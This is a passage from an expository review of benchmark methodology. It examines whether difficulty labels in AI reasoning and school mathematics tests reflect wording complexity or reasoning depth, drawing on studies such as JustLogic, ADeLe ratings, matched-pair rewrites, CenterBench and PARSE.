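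They sorted the 7,473 training problems into 100 clusters by their mathematical features, so that differences in success within a cluster should have more to do with wording. They reported five notable correlations from four of the clusters. The last column below gives the weakest correlation that would pass their significance threshold (p < 0.001), calculated here from the cluster sizes.

| Wording measure | Problems in cluster | Correlation with success | Weakest that would pass |
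|---|---|---|---|
| Average word-frequency rank | 14 | −0.82 | −0.78 |
| Parse-tree depth | 27 | −0.64 | −0.60 |
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 51 | −0.51 | −0.45 |
| Length in words | 62 | −0.43 | −0.41 |
| Length in tokens | 62 | −0.42 | −0.41 |

These correlations are probably not all flukes, so wording probably did matter for some kinds of problem. Six wording measures in 100 clusters would give 600 correlations, and if wording had no effect, fewer than one of them would pass the threshold on average.

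The sizes of the correlations are weak evidence of how strong the relationship is, though. All five are only just past the threshold, and the threshold is higher for smaller clusters. In a cluster of 14 problems, only a correlation of about −0.78 or stronger could have been listed, however weak the true relationship was. The average over all 100 clusters could still be close to zero.

The clusters may not hold reasoning constant either. For example, counting operations doesn't distinguish the shallow marble questions from the deep ones. If the deeper problems in a cluster also happen to have longer sentences, the difficulty caused by their depth will be wrongly attributed to sentence length.

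All four models are now very old, and the test can't usefully be repeated on current models because GSM8K is too easy for them. Newer evidence from other benchmarks suggests that wording has a small effect on average. Paquin and Jain found that features of the question text explained very little of the variation in difficulty on MMLU. This is an average over thousands of items, so models may still fail a minority of them because of the wording.

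### Reporting language and argument separately

*JustLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a logic benchmark with separate figures for the complexity of its language and of its arguments. One question has three premises: either relics are artifacts or dogs can bark; if relics are artifacts, fertilizers contain phosphorus; and if dogs can bark, fertilizers contain phosphorus. The model has to decide whether the statement "fertilizers contain phosphorus" is true, false or uncertain, and the correct answer is true. A program builds the argument first, then fills in sentences drawn at random from a database of about a million. Each type of logical statement has 8 to 16 possible phrasings.

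For language, Chen and colleagues report the Flesch-Kincaid grade and the number of different words in the dataset. For arguments, they report the range of sizes and the number of different structures. "No limit" in the table means that a program can generate arguments of any size.

| Dataset | Flesch-Kincaid grade | Different words | Argument sizes | Argument structures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 1.0 | 101 | No limit | No limit |
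| CLUTRR | 6.7 | 1,396 | No limit | No limit |
| LogiQA 2.0 | 17.1 | 10,004 | Not defined | Not defined |
| FOLIO | 18.8 | 4,351 | 1–7 | 76 |
| JustLogic | 20.6 | 10,557 | No limit | No limit |

Figures on the variety of wording in a dataset help in judging how far a result might apply elsewhere. A model that does well on ProofWriter can combine rules stated in a vocabulary of 101 words, but that is little evidence that it can follow arguments in ordinary prose. The figures describe the whole dataset rather than the difficulty of any item, so they can't show whether the items with the largest arguments also have the hardest wording.

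JustLogic's design makes that less likely, because the program draws its sentences from the same database for arguments of every size. The text still gets longer as the argument grows. Size also measures the total number of steps in an argument rather than its depth, and only 2.1% of the seven-step items are a single chain of seven.

GPT-5.5 answered 88.8% of the JustLogic questions correctly, so a recent model can solve most of them despite a reading grade above 20. The type of step mattered even among arguments of the same size. Averaged over the models, accuracy was 8.0 points lower on items that used modus tollens (as in "if it rained, the street is wet; the street is dry; so it didn't rain") and 10.4 points lower on items that disproved a claim by showing that it leads to a contradiction. Both types rely on negation, which is part of the logic but also makes sentences harder to read,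 so separate figures for language and argument don't settle whether the wording or the logic caused the errors.

Wording can also make an item too easy. In JustLogic, a statement whose answer is "uncertain" never appeared in the premises, and the program was much less likely to put it into one of its stock phrasings. Chen and colleagues found that a rule based on these two clues, with no reasoning, got 79.6% of the answers right. Eighteen people who each answered seven questions averaged 73.0%. None of the usual wording measures would reveal clues like these.

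### Rating each demand on its own scale

In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) rate every item separately for comprehension, reasoning and 16 other demands. They call the method ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels".

| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| General abilities (11) | Attention and scanning; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; learning and abstraction; finding relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one doesn't know; understanding other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial reasoning |
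| Knowledge (5) | Everyday; formal sciences; natural sciences; applied sciences; social sciences and humanities |
| Other sources of difficulty (2) | Atypicality (how unusual the item is); volume (how much there is to do) |

Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5+ (very high demand). Another score measures how hard the answer is to guess. Putting ten simple additions into one exercise raises the volume but not the quantitative reasoning required, which is close to the distinction between work and depth. However, the reasoning scales are ratings rather than counts of dependent steps.

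As a rule of thumb, about a tenth as many people should be able to answer questions at each level as at the level below. Zhou and colleagues based this ratio on education statistics and left a proper check for future work. Like other labels given in advance, the levels don't change when models improve.

The comprehension scale covers more than wording. One example of level 4 from Zhou and colleagues is a story told by several biased narrators, where the reader has to work out what really happened. That takes reasoning even if every sentence is simple. An example of level 5+ is a legal document full of cross-references and nested conditions. This is closer to the qualifying clauses that Pall blamed for the difficulty of IndiaFinBench's medium items.

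GPT-4o, a language model, rated each item on each scale. It received a description of the scale's six levels with three examples of each, reasoned step by step, and gave a whole number from 0 to 5. It rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, for a total of 289,944 ratings.

To check these ratings, five people rated a sample of 50 items per scale, with three people rating each item. If their ratings differed by two levels or more, they discussed the item until they agreed. Otherwise they used the majority rating. The table reports agreement on an index where 1 is perfect and 0 is what random ratings would give.

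| Scale | Between people, before discussion | GPT-4o and the people's final rating |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal comprehension | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Logical reasoning | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Average of all 18 scales | 0.83 | 0.86 |

The agreement is high, but all five raters co-wrote the paper, so people who know only the written descriptions might agree less. High agreement also doesn't prove that the reasoning scales measure reasoning. It's hard to judge how much reasoning a problem needs without being able to solve it, and some items were beyond the raters' expertise. GPT-4o solved only 34% of the Omni-MATH olympiad problems it rated.

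Convoluted wording could also raise a reasoning rating by mistake. A simple check would be to have GPT-4o rate the four marble questions. The comprehension rating should change only with the wording, and the reasoning ratings only with the depth.

### What the ratings show about reasoning benchmarks

Zhou and colleagues set two conditions for a benchmark meant to measure an ability. Its items should vary widely in how much of that ability they require, with an average of at least 2 and a standard deviation of at least 1. They should also require little of anything else, with an average below 2 on every other scale. None of the 20 benchmarks met both conditions. The items from the LSAT, an American law school entrance exam, are meant to test reading comprehension and reasoning, but they varied too little on those scales and more in the everyday and social knowledge they required.

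The cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary, and a test with only very hard reasoning problems would fail for lack of variety. The ratings are more informative. In the paper's supplement, Zhou and colleagues rated more benchmarks that people often cite as evidence about reasoning.

| Benchmark | Typical reasoning level | Other notable demands |
|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (simple arithmetic stories) | About 1 | Few |
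| GSM8K | Low | Few |
| MATH500 (500 problems from MATH) | 2–3 | Mathematical knowledge |
| GPQA | About 3 | Expert scientific knowledge |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | 3–4 | Volume, unusual items |
| OlymMATH, easy tier | 3–4 | Mathematical knowledge |
| OlymMATH, hard tier | Mostly 4 | Mathematical knowledge |
| USAMO 2025 (olympiad proofs) | 4–5 | Volume, unusual items, mathematical knowledge |

For OlymMATH, a set of olympiad-style problems, the ratings support the difficulty labels. One mid-sized model's accuracy fell from 61.8% on the easy tier to 13.3% on the hard one, and the ratings for reasoning rose while those for most other demands changed little. GPQA's "Diamond" subset, by contrast, is harder than the full set mostly because it requires more knowledge. Zhou and colleagues found that its reasoning ratings were slightly lower than the full set's.

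One half of RIMO, another olympiad benchmark, asks for numbers and the other asks for proofs, and models do worse on the proofs. RIMO's creators attribute this to weaker mathematical reasoning, but comprehension may explain part of the drop. According to the ratings, the proofs need only slightly more reasoning than the numerical problems, but noticeably more comprehension and much more skill in expression.

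Separate ratings also predict failure better than a single difficulty label. Zhou and colleagues trained a program to predict from the ratings which items each of 15 models would solve. Given one item a model had solved and one it had failed, the program gave the solved item the higher chance of success about 84% of the time. With only GPT-4o's estimate of each item's overall difficulty, the figure was 73%. On benchmarks the program hadn't seen in training, the gap narrowed to 75% versus 70%.

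Comprehension was not among the ten most useful scales for any of the three model families, which included OpenAI's o1. This fits the small effect of wording on MMLU. But a scale that overlaps with others can look useless in this kind of test even if it matters. Among items where no other demand was rated higher than comprehension, models failed more often as the comprehension level rose.

### A table that builders could publish

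Benchmark builders could publish the wording measures for each tier so that readers can see whether the hard items are also harder to read. The table below uses invented numbers for a benchmark with 100 items in each of three tiers. The last column gives each measure's correlation with the difficulty label among items of the same reasoning depth.

| Measure (average per item) | Easy | Medium | Hard | Correlation with label | Same, at equal depth |
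|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 38 | 51 | 67 | 0.58 | 0.06 |
| Noun phrases | 11 | 15 | 20 | 0.55 | 0.08 |
| Words per sentence | 11 | 13 | 17 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 4.3 | 5.1 | 6.6 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Parse-tree depth | 7.1 | 7.8 | 9.0 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Word-frequency rank | 1,900 | 2,000 | 1,950 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Different words in the first 30 | 23 | 23 | 23 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
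| Comprehension rating (0–5) | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

In this example, hard items have more words and noun phrases, but only because deeper problems take longer to state. At equal depth, the correlations with difficulty fall to 0.06 and 0.08. Both could easily be zero, since a correlation measured on 300 items is uncertain by about 0.11 either way. Sentence length is a real problem because the hard items have longer sentences than their depth explains.

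If the difficulty labels came from counting steps, a drop in accuracy on the hard tier could be partly due to the long sentences. If they came from pass rates, the long sentences may be one reason those items were labeled hard. In both cases, the benchmark's builder could split the long sentences and test the items again.

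## Rewriting questions while keeping the reasoning fixed

When accuracy falls as sentences get longer, the cause may be the length itself or something else that tends to come with it. Martiniello (2009), in *Linguistic Complexity, Schematic Representations, and Differential Item Functioning for English Language Learners*, found this problem in a state mathematics test for American fourth-graders. Questions on data and probability tended to have much more complex language than questions on other topics, so a pupil who failed one might have struggled with the grammar or with probability. An analyst can adjust for topic, but not for features that nobody has measured.

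A matched pair is two versions of an item that differ in wording but share everything else, including the topic, the numbers and the steps of the solution. If solvers do worse on one version, the cause has to be the wording or chance.

### Building and testing a pair

The writer first lists the steps of the solution. For the deep marble question, these are 12 − 3, 2 × 9, 18 + 5 and the final sum. The writer then changes the wording and checks that the new version needs the same steps in the same order.

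A rewritten question can keep the same final answer but require different reasoning, so checking only the answer isn't enough. If "Ben has 3 fewer than Ana" becomes "Ben has 9 marbles", the total is still 62, but the solver has one fewer step to do. If it becomes "Ana has 3 more than Ben", the solver has to reverse the relation before subtracting. Fisher-Hoch and colleagues had similar trouble when they rewrote exam questions.

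People who haven't seen the answer key should solve the rewritten question and show their working. A readability formula can show that one version is easier to read, but not that the two mean the same thing. A program can also write both versions from one set of facts, as long as its sentence templates don't change the meaning.

Someone who has solved one version of a question will remember the answer, so each person should see only one version, chosen at random. An AI model can answer both in separate conversations. A model often gives different answers to the same text, so it should attempt each version several times. Otherwise, random variation can look like an effect of the wording.

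If a model saw a public benchmark question in training, it may fail a rewritten version because it can no longer rely on memory, even if the new wording is no harder. This may be why Llama 3.3 failed on logic formulas after Verma renamed their variables. Writing both versions from scratch avoids this problem.

The last step is to compare the results within each pair. Here are invented results for a model on 200 pairs, with one attempt per version to keep the example simple:

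| | Convoluted version right | Convoluted version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain version right | 158 | 22 |
| Plain version wrong | 2 | 18 |

The model answers 180 of the 200 plain versions correctly (90%) and 160 of the convoluted ones (80%). In 176 pairs the result is the same for both versions, so the evidence that wording matters comes from the other 24. The model gets only the plain version right in 22 of these and only the convoluted version right in 2. The 10-point difference has a margin of error of about 4.6 points. With 200 plain questions and 200 unrelated convoluted ones, the same accuracies would give a margin of about 6.9 points, and the two sets might also differ in something other than wording.

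### Splitting a gap between tiers

Pairs at two depths show how much of the gap between an easy and a hard tier comes from reasoning. Suppose a model has these accuracies on many items built like the four marble questions:

| | Plain | Convoluted |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 90% | 70% |
| Deep | 80% | 60% |

Now suppose a benchmark labels the shallow items easy and the deep ones hard. Its writers used convoluted wording in 20% of the easy items and 80% of the hard ones. The model's scores are:

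- easy tier: 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 70 = 86%
- hard tier: 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 60 = 64%

The accuracy gap between the two tiers is 22 points. Greater reasoning depth lowers accuracy by 10 points in either wording, so the gap would be 10 points if both tiers had the same mix of wording. Convoluted wording lowers accuracy by 20 points at either depth and is 60 percentage points more common in the hard tier, so it accounts for the other 0.6 × 20 = 12 points. Attributing the whole gap to reasoning would more than double the estimate of its effect.

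This split is simple because depth and wording don't interact, meaning that convoluted wording lowers accuracy by the same amount on shallow and deep items. Suppose instead that accuracy on deep, convoluted items is 45%, perhaps because the model makes more mistakes in a long chain of reasoning when it also has to parse difficult grammar. Accuracy on the hard tier is then 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 45 = 52%, and the gap grows to 34 points.

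| Source of the gap | Points |
|---|---|
| Depth, at its cost in plain wording | 10 |
| Convoluted wording, at its cost in shallow items | 0.6 × 20 = 12 |
| Extra loss on items that are both deep and convoluted | 0.8 × 15 = 12 |

The last 12 points come from the combination of depth and wording, and no calculation can assign them to either one alone. Depth lowers accuracy by 13 points if both tiers have the easy tier's mix of wording, and by 22 points if both have the hard tier's mix. Both calculations are correct, so it is best to publish all four accuracies.

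Whether there is an interaction also depends on the scale. In the first example, convoluted wording costs 20 points at both depths. On the scale that item response theory uses, the fall from 90% to 70% for shallow items is 1.35 units and the fall from 80% to 60% for deep items is 0.98, so wording matters less for the deep items. Wording can also seem to matter only for deep items because the shallow ones are too easy to show its effect, as when a model gets nearly all of them right in both wordings.

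### Simplified mathematics tests in schools

Education researchers have long compared original and simplified versions of test questions, mostly to find out whether mathematics tests are unfair to pupils who are still learning English. In *The Language Factor in Mathematics Tests*, Abedi and Lord (2001) gave 1,174 eighth-graders original and simplified questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, an American national test. Scores were slightly higher on the simplified questions. English learners and pupils in lower-level mathematics classes were among the groups that gained more.

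CRESST, an American research centre for educational testing, describes a similar experiment with 1,394 eighth-graders from schools with many Spanish speakers. The researchers randomly gave pupils in each class the questions in the original English, simplified English or Spanish. They simplified the grammar and everyday vocabulary but kept the mathematical terms. Pupils did best on the simplified English and worst on the Spanish. So questions aren't always easier in a language that many pupils speak at home, perhaps because pupils who learn mathematics in English don't know its terms in Spanish.

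*Accommodations for English Language Learner Students* (Sato, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2010) reports a larger experiment, done for the US Department of Education. The researchers collected 256 questions from national and Californian tests and looked for ones whose language they could simplify. After reviews by specialists, interviews with nine pupils and a pilot test, they had 25 matched pairs. Within each class, they randomly assigned pupils to answer either the 25 original questions or the simplified ones.

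The results below come from an official review of the study, the What Works Clearinghouse's *WWC Review of the Report "Accommodations for English Language Learner Students"* (2012), and cover 4,617 pupils in grades 7 and 8. The effect size is the gain divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary within a group.

| Group | Pupils | Mean score, original (out of 25) | Mean score, simplified (out of 25) | Gain | Effect size |
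|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English learners | 1,214 | 8.40 | 9.16 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| Other pupils, below proficient in English language arts | 1,625 | 10.23 | 10.69 | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| Other pupils, proficient in English language arts | 1,778 | 15.59 | 15.63 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

English learners gained about three-quarters of a question when the wording was simplified, while proficient pupils gained almost nothing. The gap between the two groups fell by a tenth, from 7.19 marks on the original questions to 6.47 on the simplified ones. The rest of the gap must come from differences in mathematical knowledge, language problems that the rewriting didn't fix, or other differences between the groups.

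Sato and colleagues got an effect of 0.16 for English learners because they divided by the standard deviation of all three groups combined. They also estimated ability with three IRT models, which gave effects of 0.17, 0.12 and 0.09. English learners gained most under all four methods, but the differences between the groups' gains were statistically significant only under the Rasch model.

An effect of 0.17 is more than half of the 0.32 that Sato and colleagues estimate pupils typically gain in a year of school. But Jamal Abedi, who advised the study, told Education Week (2010) that the effect for English learners was "relatively small". The effect would probably be smaller on a complete test, because Sato and colleagues chose questions whose wording they could simplify.

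They also checked whether the simplified questions still measured the same mathematics. Scores on the two versions correlated about equally well with scores on the state's mathematics test, but this check covered only the proficient pupils, for whom the wording hardly mattered. Better evidence comes from the English learners, whose answers to different questions were more consistent on the simplified version (reliability 0.68, against 0.61), as we would expect if the original wording added noise.

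### Comparing pupils of equal ability

Differential item functioning (DIF) is a way to look for wording problems without rewriting questions. An analyst compares how two groups did on one question, after matching pupils by their results on the rest of the test. Suppose that, among pupils with about 25 marks out of 39, 70% of fluent English speakers and 50% of English learners get a question right. The two groups have similar marks, so something about this question makes it harder for English learners.

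Martiniello applied this method to answers from 68,839 fourth-graders, including 3,179 English learners. Ten experts rated the grammar and vocabulary of each question, ignoring mathematical terms. Across the 34 questions that markers scored as simply right or wrong, the correlation between complex language and extra difficulty for English learners was 0.58.

This link was weaker in questions with a diagram, table or equation that showed how the quantities were related. In those questions, each extra point of complexity added about 0.05 units to the difficulty gap between the groups, compared with 0.14 in the other questions. Ordinary pictures of objects didn't have the same effect.

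These results are correlations, and 34 questions are too few to separate language from every other feature. Questions on data and probability were harder than expected for English learners, but that effect was no longer significant once Martiniello adjusted for language and diagrams. This suggests the language was responsible, though English learners may also have had less teaching on those topics. Martiniello recommends experiments with simplified questions to test whether language is the cause.

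DIF also can't detect bad wording that makes every question harder for English learners by the same amount, just as anchor questions can't reveal translations that are all equally clumsy. A matched pair would reveal the problem, because those learners would do better on the simplified version.

Interviews can show what readers misunderstand. Martiniello asked 24 fourth-grade English learners from Spanish-speaking homes to read the test questions aloud, explain them in English or Spanish, and point out what they couldn't understand. In a related study from 2008, a child took the "one" in "a spinner identical to the one below" to mean the number. The questions with large DIF had features that a readability formula would mostly miss: nested clauses, words with several meanings, words that children usually learn at home, references to American culture, and awkward line breaks.

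### Why the average effect is small

In most studies, simpler wording helps only a little on average. Sato and colleagues cite a 2009 review in which the mean effect of simplification for English learners was 0.03. Bednorz, Kleine and vom Hofe (2024), in *Effects of domain-specific linguistic factors on the difficulty of mathematics tasks*, also report that scores improved little or not at all in simplification studies.

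Ehmke, Leiss and Heine (2025), in *Effects of linguistic demands of reality-based mathematical tasks*, found that linguistic demands had an effect of 0.12 on students' performance, far below what mathematics teachers had predicted. An expert who assigns difficulty labels by judgment alone may therefore give complicated wording too much weight.

Single features of the language are also unreliable guides to a question's difficulty. In the earlier research that Martiniello reviews, the numbers of passive sentences and subordinate clauses had no significant effect in any of the tests, and only question length had a fairly consistent effect. Scores that combined several features were better guides, probably because a reader can cope with one obstacle more easily than with several at once.

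Adding words can make a question easier. Kan and Bulut (2015) gave sixth-graders the same mathematics questions in two forms, word problems and mathematical notation, and the word problems were easier. A familiar story may suggest which operation to use, while pupils have to learn to read notation.

A small average effect can hide large differences between solvers and between questions. In the study by Sato and colleagues, a sample of only proficient readers would have shown no effect. Similarly, a strong AI model may still answer correctly after changes in wording that make a weaker one fail, so researchers should report results for each model.

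### Nested sentences

*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) tests language models on sentences with clauses inside clauses. A level 1 sentence has one such clause, as in "The cat that the dog chased meowed", and each level up to 6 adds another. The benchmark, CenterBench, has 360 sentences and 9,720 questions about them. Half the sentences describe plausible events and half describe implausible ones, such as a mailman showing a waiter to his seat.

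At each level, the plausible and implausible sentences have the same grammar. Comparing a model's accuracy on the two shows how much it relies on what usually happens instead of working out who did what. The table gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy on the simplest questions, such as "What did the dog do?", with and without extended reasoning, in which the model writes out its working before it answers.

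| Level | Plausible, without reasoning | Implausible, without reasoning | Plausible, with reasoning | Implausible, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2% | 95.4% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 84.1% | 66.9% | 97.9% | 93.4% |
| 6 | 80.9% | 43.0% | 94.6% | 91.9% |

Without extended reasoning, the model did 38 points worse on implausible sentences at level 6. With it, the difference was under 3 points. The model could evidently work out the grammar of most of these sentences, but only by writing out its reasoning.

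The fall from level 1 to level 6 is harder to interpret, because each extra clause also adds a character and an event. A matched pair for nesting would keep the characters and events the same. One version could be "The cat that the dog that the boy saw chased meowed", and the other "The boy saw the dog. The dog chased the cat. The cat meowed."

CenterBench's hardest questions, which ask about causes and consequences, have a different problem, which is that their wording can be vague. Even with extended reasoning, Claude got only 73% of them right on plausible level 1 sentences and 58% on implausible ones, although these sentences have just two characters. One question asks for the consequence of a dog's "involvement" in a sentence where a mailman startles the dog and it barks, and the expected answer is "none". A model could understand the sentence perfectly and still get this question wrong.

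Madhusudan and colleagues also tested 24 people, each on one sentence. Accuracy on the plausible sentences fell from 83% at level 1 to 39% at level 3, then rose to 72% at level 4. Each figure comes from three people who each answered six questions about the same sentence, so the rise may only mean that the level 4 sentence was easy.

### Trivial questions that look like famous puzzles

Wording can also make a question seem harder than it is. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) wrote 812 trivial questions that resemble famous paradoxes. One mentions a room of people and the chance that two of them share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is 1. Models such as Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 often wrote that the question resembled the Birthday Paradox, then applied that puzzle's complicated solution.

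Adding irrelevant mathematical puzzles to these questions tended to raise accuracy, most clearly for OpenAI's o3. Gema and colleagues think the extra text made the paradox harder to recognise. Similar additions tended to lower accuracy on ordinary counting questions, such as how many fruits a person with an apple and an orange has. A difficulty measure based on length would have rated both kinds of question as harder after the additions, which would have been wrong for the paradoxes.

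Extended reasoning didn't reliably help here, though it had with nested sentences. On the counting questions with five added puzzles, DeepSeek R1 was right in about 70% of its shortest responses and 30% of its longest. Long responses may result from trouble with a question as much as they cause it, since a model that hasn't reached an answer will probably keep writing.

It is not entirely clear what counts as a mistake on the paradox questions, because a model may treat the wording as a slip and answer the question the person seems to have meant. A fairer test would compare the birthday version with "There are 23 people in a room. How many rooms are there?", which asks the same odd question but doesn't resemble the paradox.

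### Cleaning and rephrasing a benchmark

*Garbage In, Reasoning Out* (Mousavi, Cecchinato and colleagues, 2025) examines existing benchmarks of social reasoning. It reports flaws in 576 of 1,954 questions from SocialIQa, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. The largest group, 361 questions, had problems of meaning such as ambiguous wording or missing details.

GPT-4 scored 90% on the 1,378 remaining questions, up from 81% on the full set, and o1-preview scored 92%, up from 80%. So o1-preview must have matched the answer key on only about half of the flawed questions, and flaws in the questions probably caused many of its apparent failures of social reasoning.

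Mousavi and colleagues then had GPT-4o rephrase each remaining question in five ways. They report that the scores of all five models they tested varied considerably between phrasings, and conclude that high scores depend on particular words more than on reasoning.

That conclusion may be too strong. People checked only 15% of the rephrasings, and a small change in wording can easily change the best answer to a question about feelings or motives. If a rephrased question replaces "annoyed" with "angry", the model may be right to change its answer. A stricter test would have people answer every version and keep only the pairs on which they agree. The five models are also old (the strongest are GPT-4 and o1-preview), so the results may not apply to current ones.

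### When the language is part of the test

One objection to simplifying questions is that understanding difficult language may be part of what the test measures. In a test of deduction, words such as "not", "unless" and "only if" express the logical relations. In a test of legal reasoning, a reader who misses an exception inside an exception has misread the law, and a case can depend on whether a rule says "the committee may refuse" or "the committee must refuse".

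Mathematics has the same problem with its technical terms. In one set of American state tests that Martiniello reviews, difficult mathematical vocabulary was the only language feature associated with lower scores in all three grades. Martiniello still excludes these words from the measure of language difficulty because knowing them is part of knowing mathematics. In *Academic language demands and math-specific demands in test items*, Rewer, Greefrath and Sachse point out that researchers often treat language demands as irrelevant to mathematics, although it remains unclear how the two are related.

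In many of these cases, a feature of an item's language should be rewritten if a solver could have the full ability the test is meant to measure and still fail because of that feature alone. Otherwise, the feature should stay.

| Test | Language feature | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday arithmetic | "a quantity deficient by 3" | Rewrite | "3 fewer" needs the same subtraction |
| School geometry | "perimeter" | Keep | Knowing the term is part of geometry |
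| School geometry | A story set on a "veranda" | Rewrite | A more familiar setting would do |
| Deduction | "unless" | Keep | The word states a logical relation |
| Deduction | Three premises in one nested sentence | Rewrite | Three sentences can state the same premises |
| Reading legislation | An exception inside an exception | Keep | Real laws contain them |

Builders should apply the rule before they see any results. Otherwise they could dismiss as irrelevant any wording that lowers the score of a model they favour.

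The rule only works if the construct is specific enough. "Reasoning" doesn't settle whether a double negative belongs in a test, but "drawing conclusions from premises in plain English" comes closer. Where people still disagree, a benchmark builder can keep both versions of the question and report both scores. If a model applies a tax rule correctly when it's written in plain English but fails on the original legal text, it can follow the rule but can't reliably read the law. Someone who wants to use the model on real tax law needs to know both.

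## How people check difficulty labels

A benchmark builder can check difficulty labels without rewriting any questions, most simply by having people answer the questions or say how hard the questions look. The check is blind if these people don't see the assigned labels. Blinding matters because someone who knows that a question is labeled "hard" can usually think of a reason to agree.

For *CrossCheck-Bench* (2025), which tests how models handle conflicts between images and text, annotators gave each task one of three difficulty levels as they annotated it. They then compared batches in several rounds to keep their standards from drifting. This helps keep the labels consistent, but the annotators could still be consistently wrong about what people find hard.

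### Four ways to run a check

| Design | What it measures | What can distort the result |
|---|---|---|
| People answer the items | How often this group gets them right | Guessing, tiredness, wrong answer keys, the choice of people |
| People rate the items | How hard the items look | Long or unfamiliar text, knowing the answer, shared beliefs about difficulty |
| People compare items in pairs | Which items look harder than others | The same as for ratings, plus the order in which the two items appear |
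| People answer against a clock | How long reading and solving take together | Reading speed, carefulness, giving up early |

The only direct way to check whether people fail the hard items more often is to have them answer the items. Guessing can hide part of the difference. If people know 60% of the answers to the easy yes/no questions and 20% of the answers to the hard ones, and toss a coin for the rest, they will score 80% and 60% on average, so a gap of 40 points in knowledge becomes a gap of 20 in the results. If the hard items all come last, accuracy on them may also fall because people are tired.

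Ratings are much quicker to collect. But a rater can easily mistake a long question for a hard one, and a rater who has read the answer may forget how hard it was to find.

Pairwise comparison avoids the need for a scale that everyone understands in the same way. *Comparative judgement in education research* explains the idea with weights: people vary when they estimate the weight of one object, but are consistent when they make relative judgements. Analysts usually turn the choices into a scale with the Bradley-Terry model:

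P(a judge picks A as harder) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(A − B)))

This has the same form as the Rasch model, with a second item in place of the solver, but the distance between two items on the resulting scale reflects how consistently judges call one harder than the other. Nearly every judge would say that 12 × 13 is harder than 12 + 13, which puts the two far apart even if almost every adult with a pencil gets both right.

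The order in which a judge sees the two items can also affect the choice. In *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) showed language model judges each pair of medical exam questions in both orders. When the models also received a written guide to what makes such questions hard, their choices depended more on the order. Human judges may behave differently, but showing half of them the reverse order takes no extra work.

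The time people take to answer a question includes reading as well as reasoning. At four words a second, the plain marble questions take 8 seconds to read and the convoluted ones take 15, before any extra time for working out the grammar. A timed check would therefore make the convoluted versions look harder even if everyone solved them correctly. People who give up after ten seconds have the opposite effect, making a hard item look easy. Leaving out wrong answers removes those people, but it also removes many of the people who found the item hardest.

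### PARSE: a rule against hard wording

In *Parse*, Mozafari, Mousavinasab and Jatowt (2026) describe PARSE, their benchmark of 10,800 questions in Persian. They tried to keep difficult wording out of the hard tier and then checked the labels with people. They had the language model GPT-4o write the questions in batches of 30, with ten easy, ten medium and ten hard questions in each, so each label was at first the difficulty they had requested.

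The questions have three formats: yes/no, multiple choice and short answer. Half the questions in each format require combining several facts, and the other half require other kinds of inference. Each half has three subtypes, such as questions with a negation or with no correct answer. That makes 18 kinds of question, with 200 at each difficulty level.

Mozafari and colleagues wanted the difficulty of hard questions to come from reasoning depth, the way their parts combine, or subtle contrasts in meaning. They say they rejected hard questions that depended on convoluted grammar or obscure vocabulary. They wrote this rule into the prompts and filtered the questions afterwards, but they don't report how many they rejected or how they decided. The rule is also unclear in some cases, because a subtle contrast in meaning can be a matter of wording. For example, a question that depends on the difference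 between "most" and "nearly all" partly tests vocabulary.

Twelve native Persian speakers then rated 1,080 questions from 1 to 5, in four groups of three that each rated a different 270 questions. The average scores were 4.4 for lack of ambiguity, 4.7 for readability and 4.4 for correctness. With scores this high, very convoluted Persian wording is probably uncommon in the questions.

The published averages are for each group of raters, not for each difficulty tier, so they don't show whether the hard questions are harder to read. For example, an overall readability of 4.7 could come from tier averages of 4.9, 4.7 and 4.4. The data to compare tiers should already exist, because each group rated five questions of every kind in every tier, which makes 360 questions per tier.

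To check the difficulty labels, three annotators answered 270 questions without seeing the labels. They knew each question's format but not its subtype. In all three formats, their accuracy was highest on questions labeled easy, lower on those labeled medium and lowest on those labeled hard.

### How much 270 questions can show

The 270 questions include 90 from each tier, with 30 in each format. If accuracy is 80% and each question counts as one independent observation, the 95% margin of error is about 8 points for a whole tier and 14 points for a tier within one format. The margin for the gap between two tiers is larger, at about 12 points overall and 20 points within one format, so the size of any single gap is very uncertain.

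The order of the tiers is more convincing than the size of the gaps between them. If the labels were unrelated to difficulty, each of the six possible orders of three tiers would be equally likely, and the expected order would appear in all three formats about once in 216 tries (6 × 6 × 6). The result is therefore unlikely to be luck, and is good evidence that the hard questions are harder for these three people.

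Three people answered each question, which narrows the margins somewhat. The table shows how much adding people or questions would narrow them further. Its figures are based on an assumed average accuracy of 80% and an assumed standard deviation of 20 points in pass rates among questions in the same tier.

| Questions in the tier | People per question | Total answers | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
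| 30 | 1 | 30 | 14 |
| 30 | 3 | 90 | 10 |
| 90 | 1 | 90 | 8 |
| 90 | 3 | 270 | 6 |
| 90 | 30 | 2,700 | 4 |
| 300 | 3 | 900 | 3 |

Increasing the number of questions from 90 to 300 reduces the margin more than increasing the number of people from three to 30, and needs a third as many answers. Adding people can't make up for an unusual sample of questions. But a builder needs many people to judge a single question. With three people, a question's pass rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so the PARSE check provides little evidence about whether any particular question has the right label.

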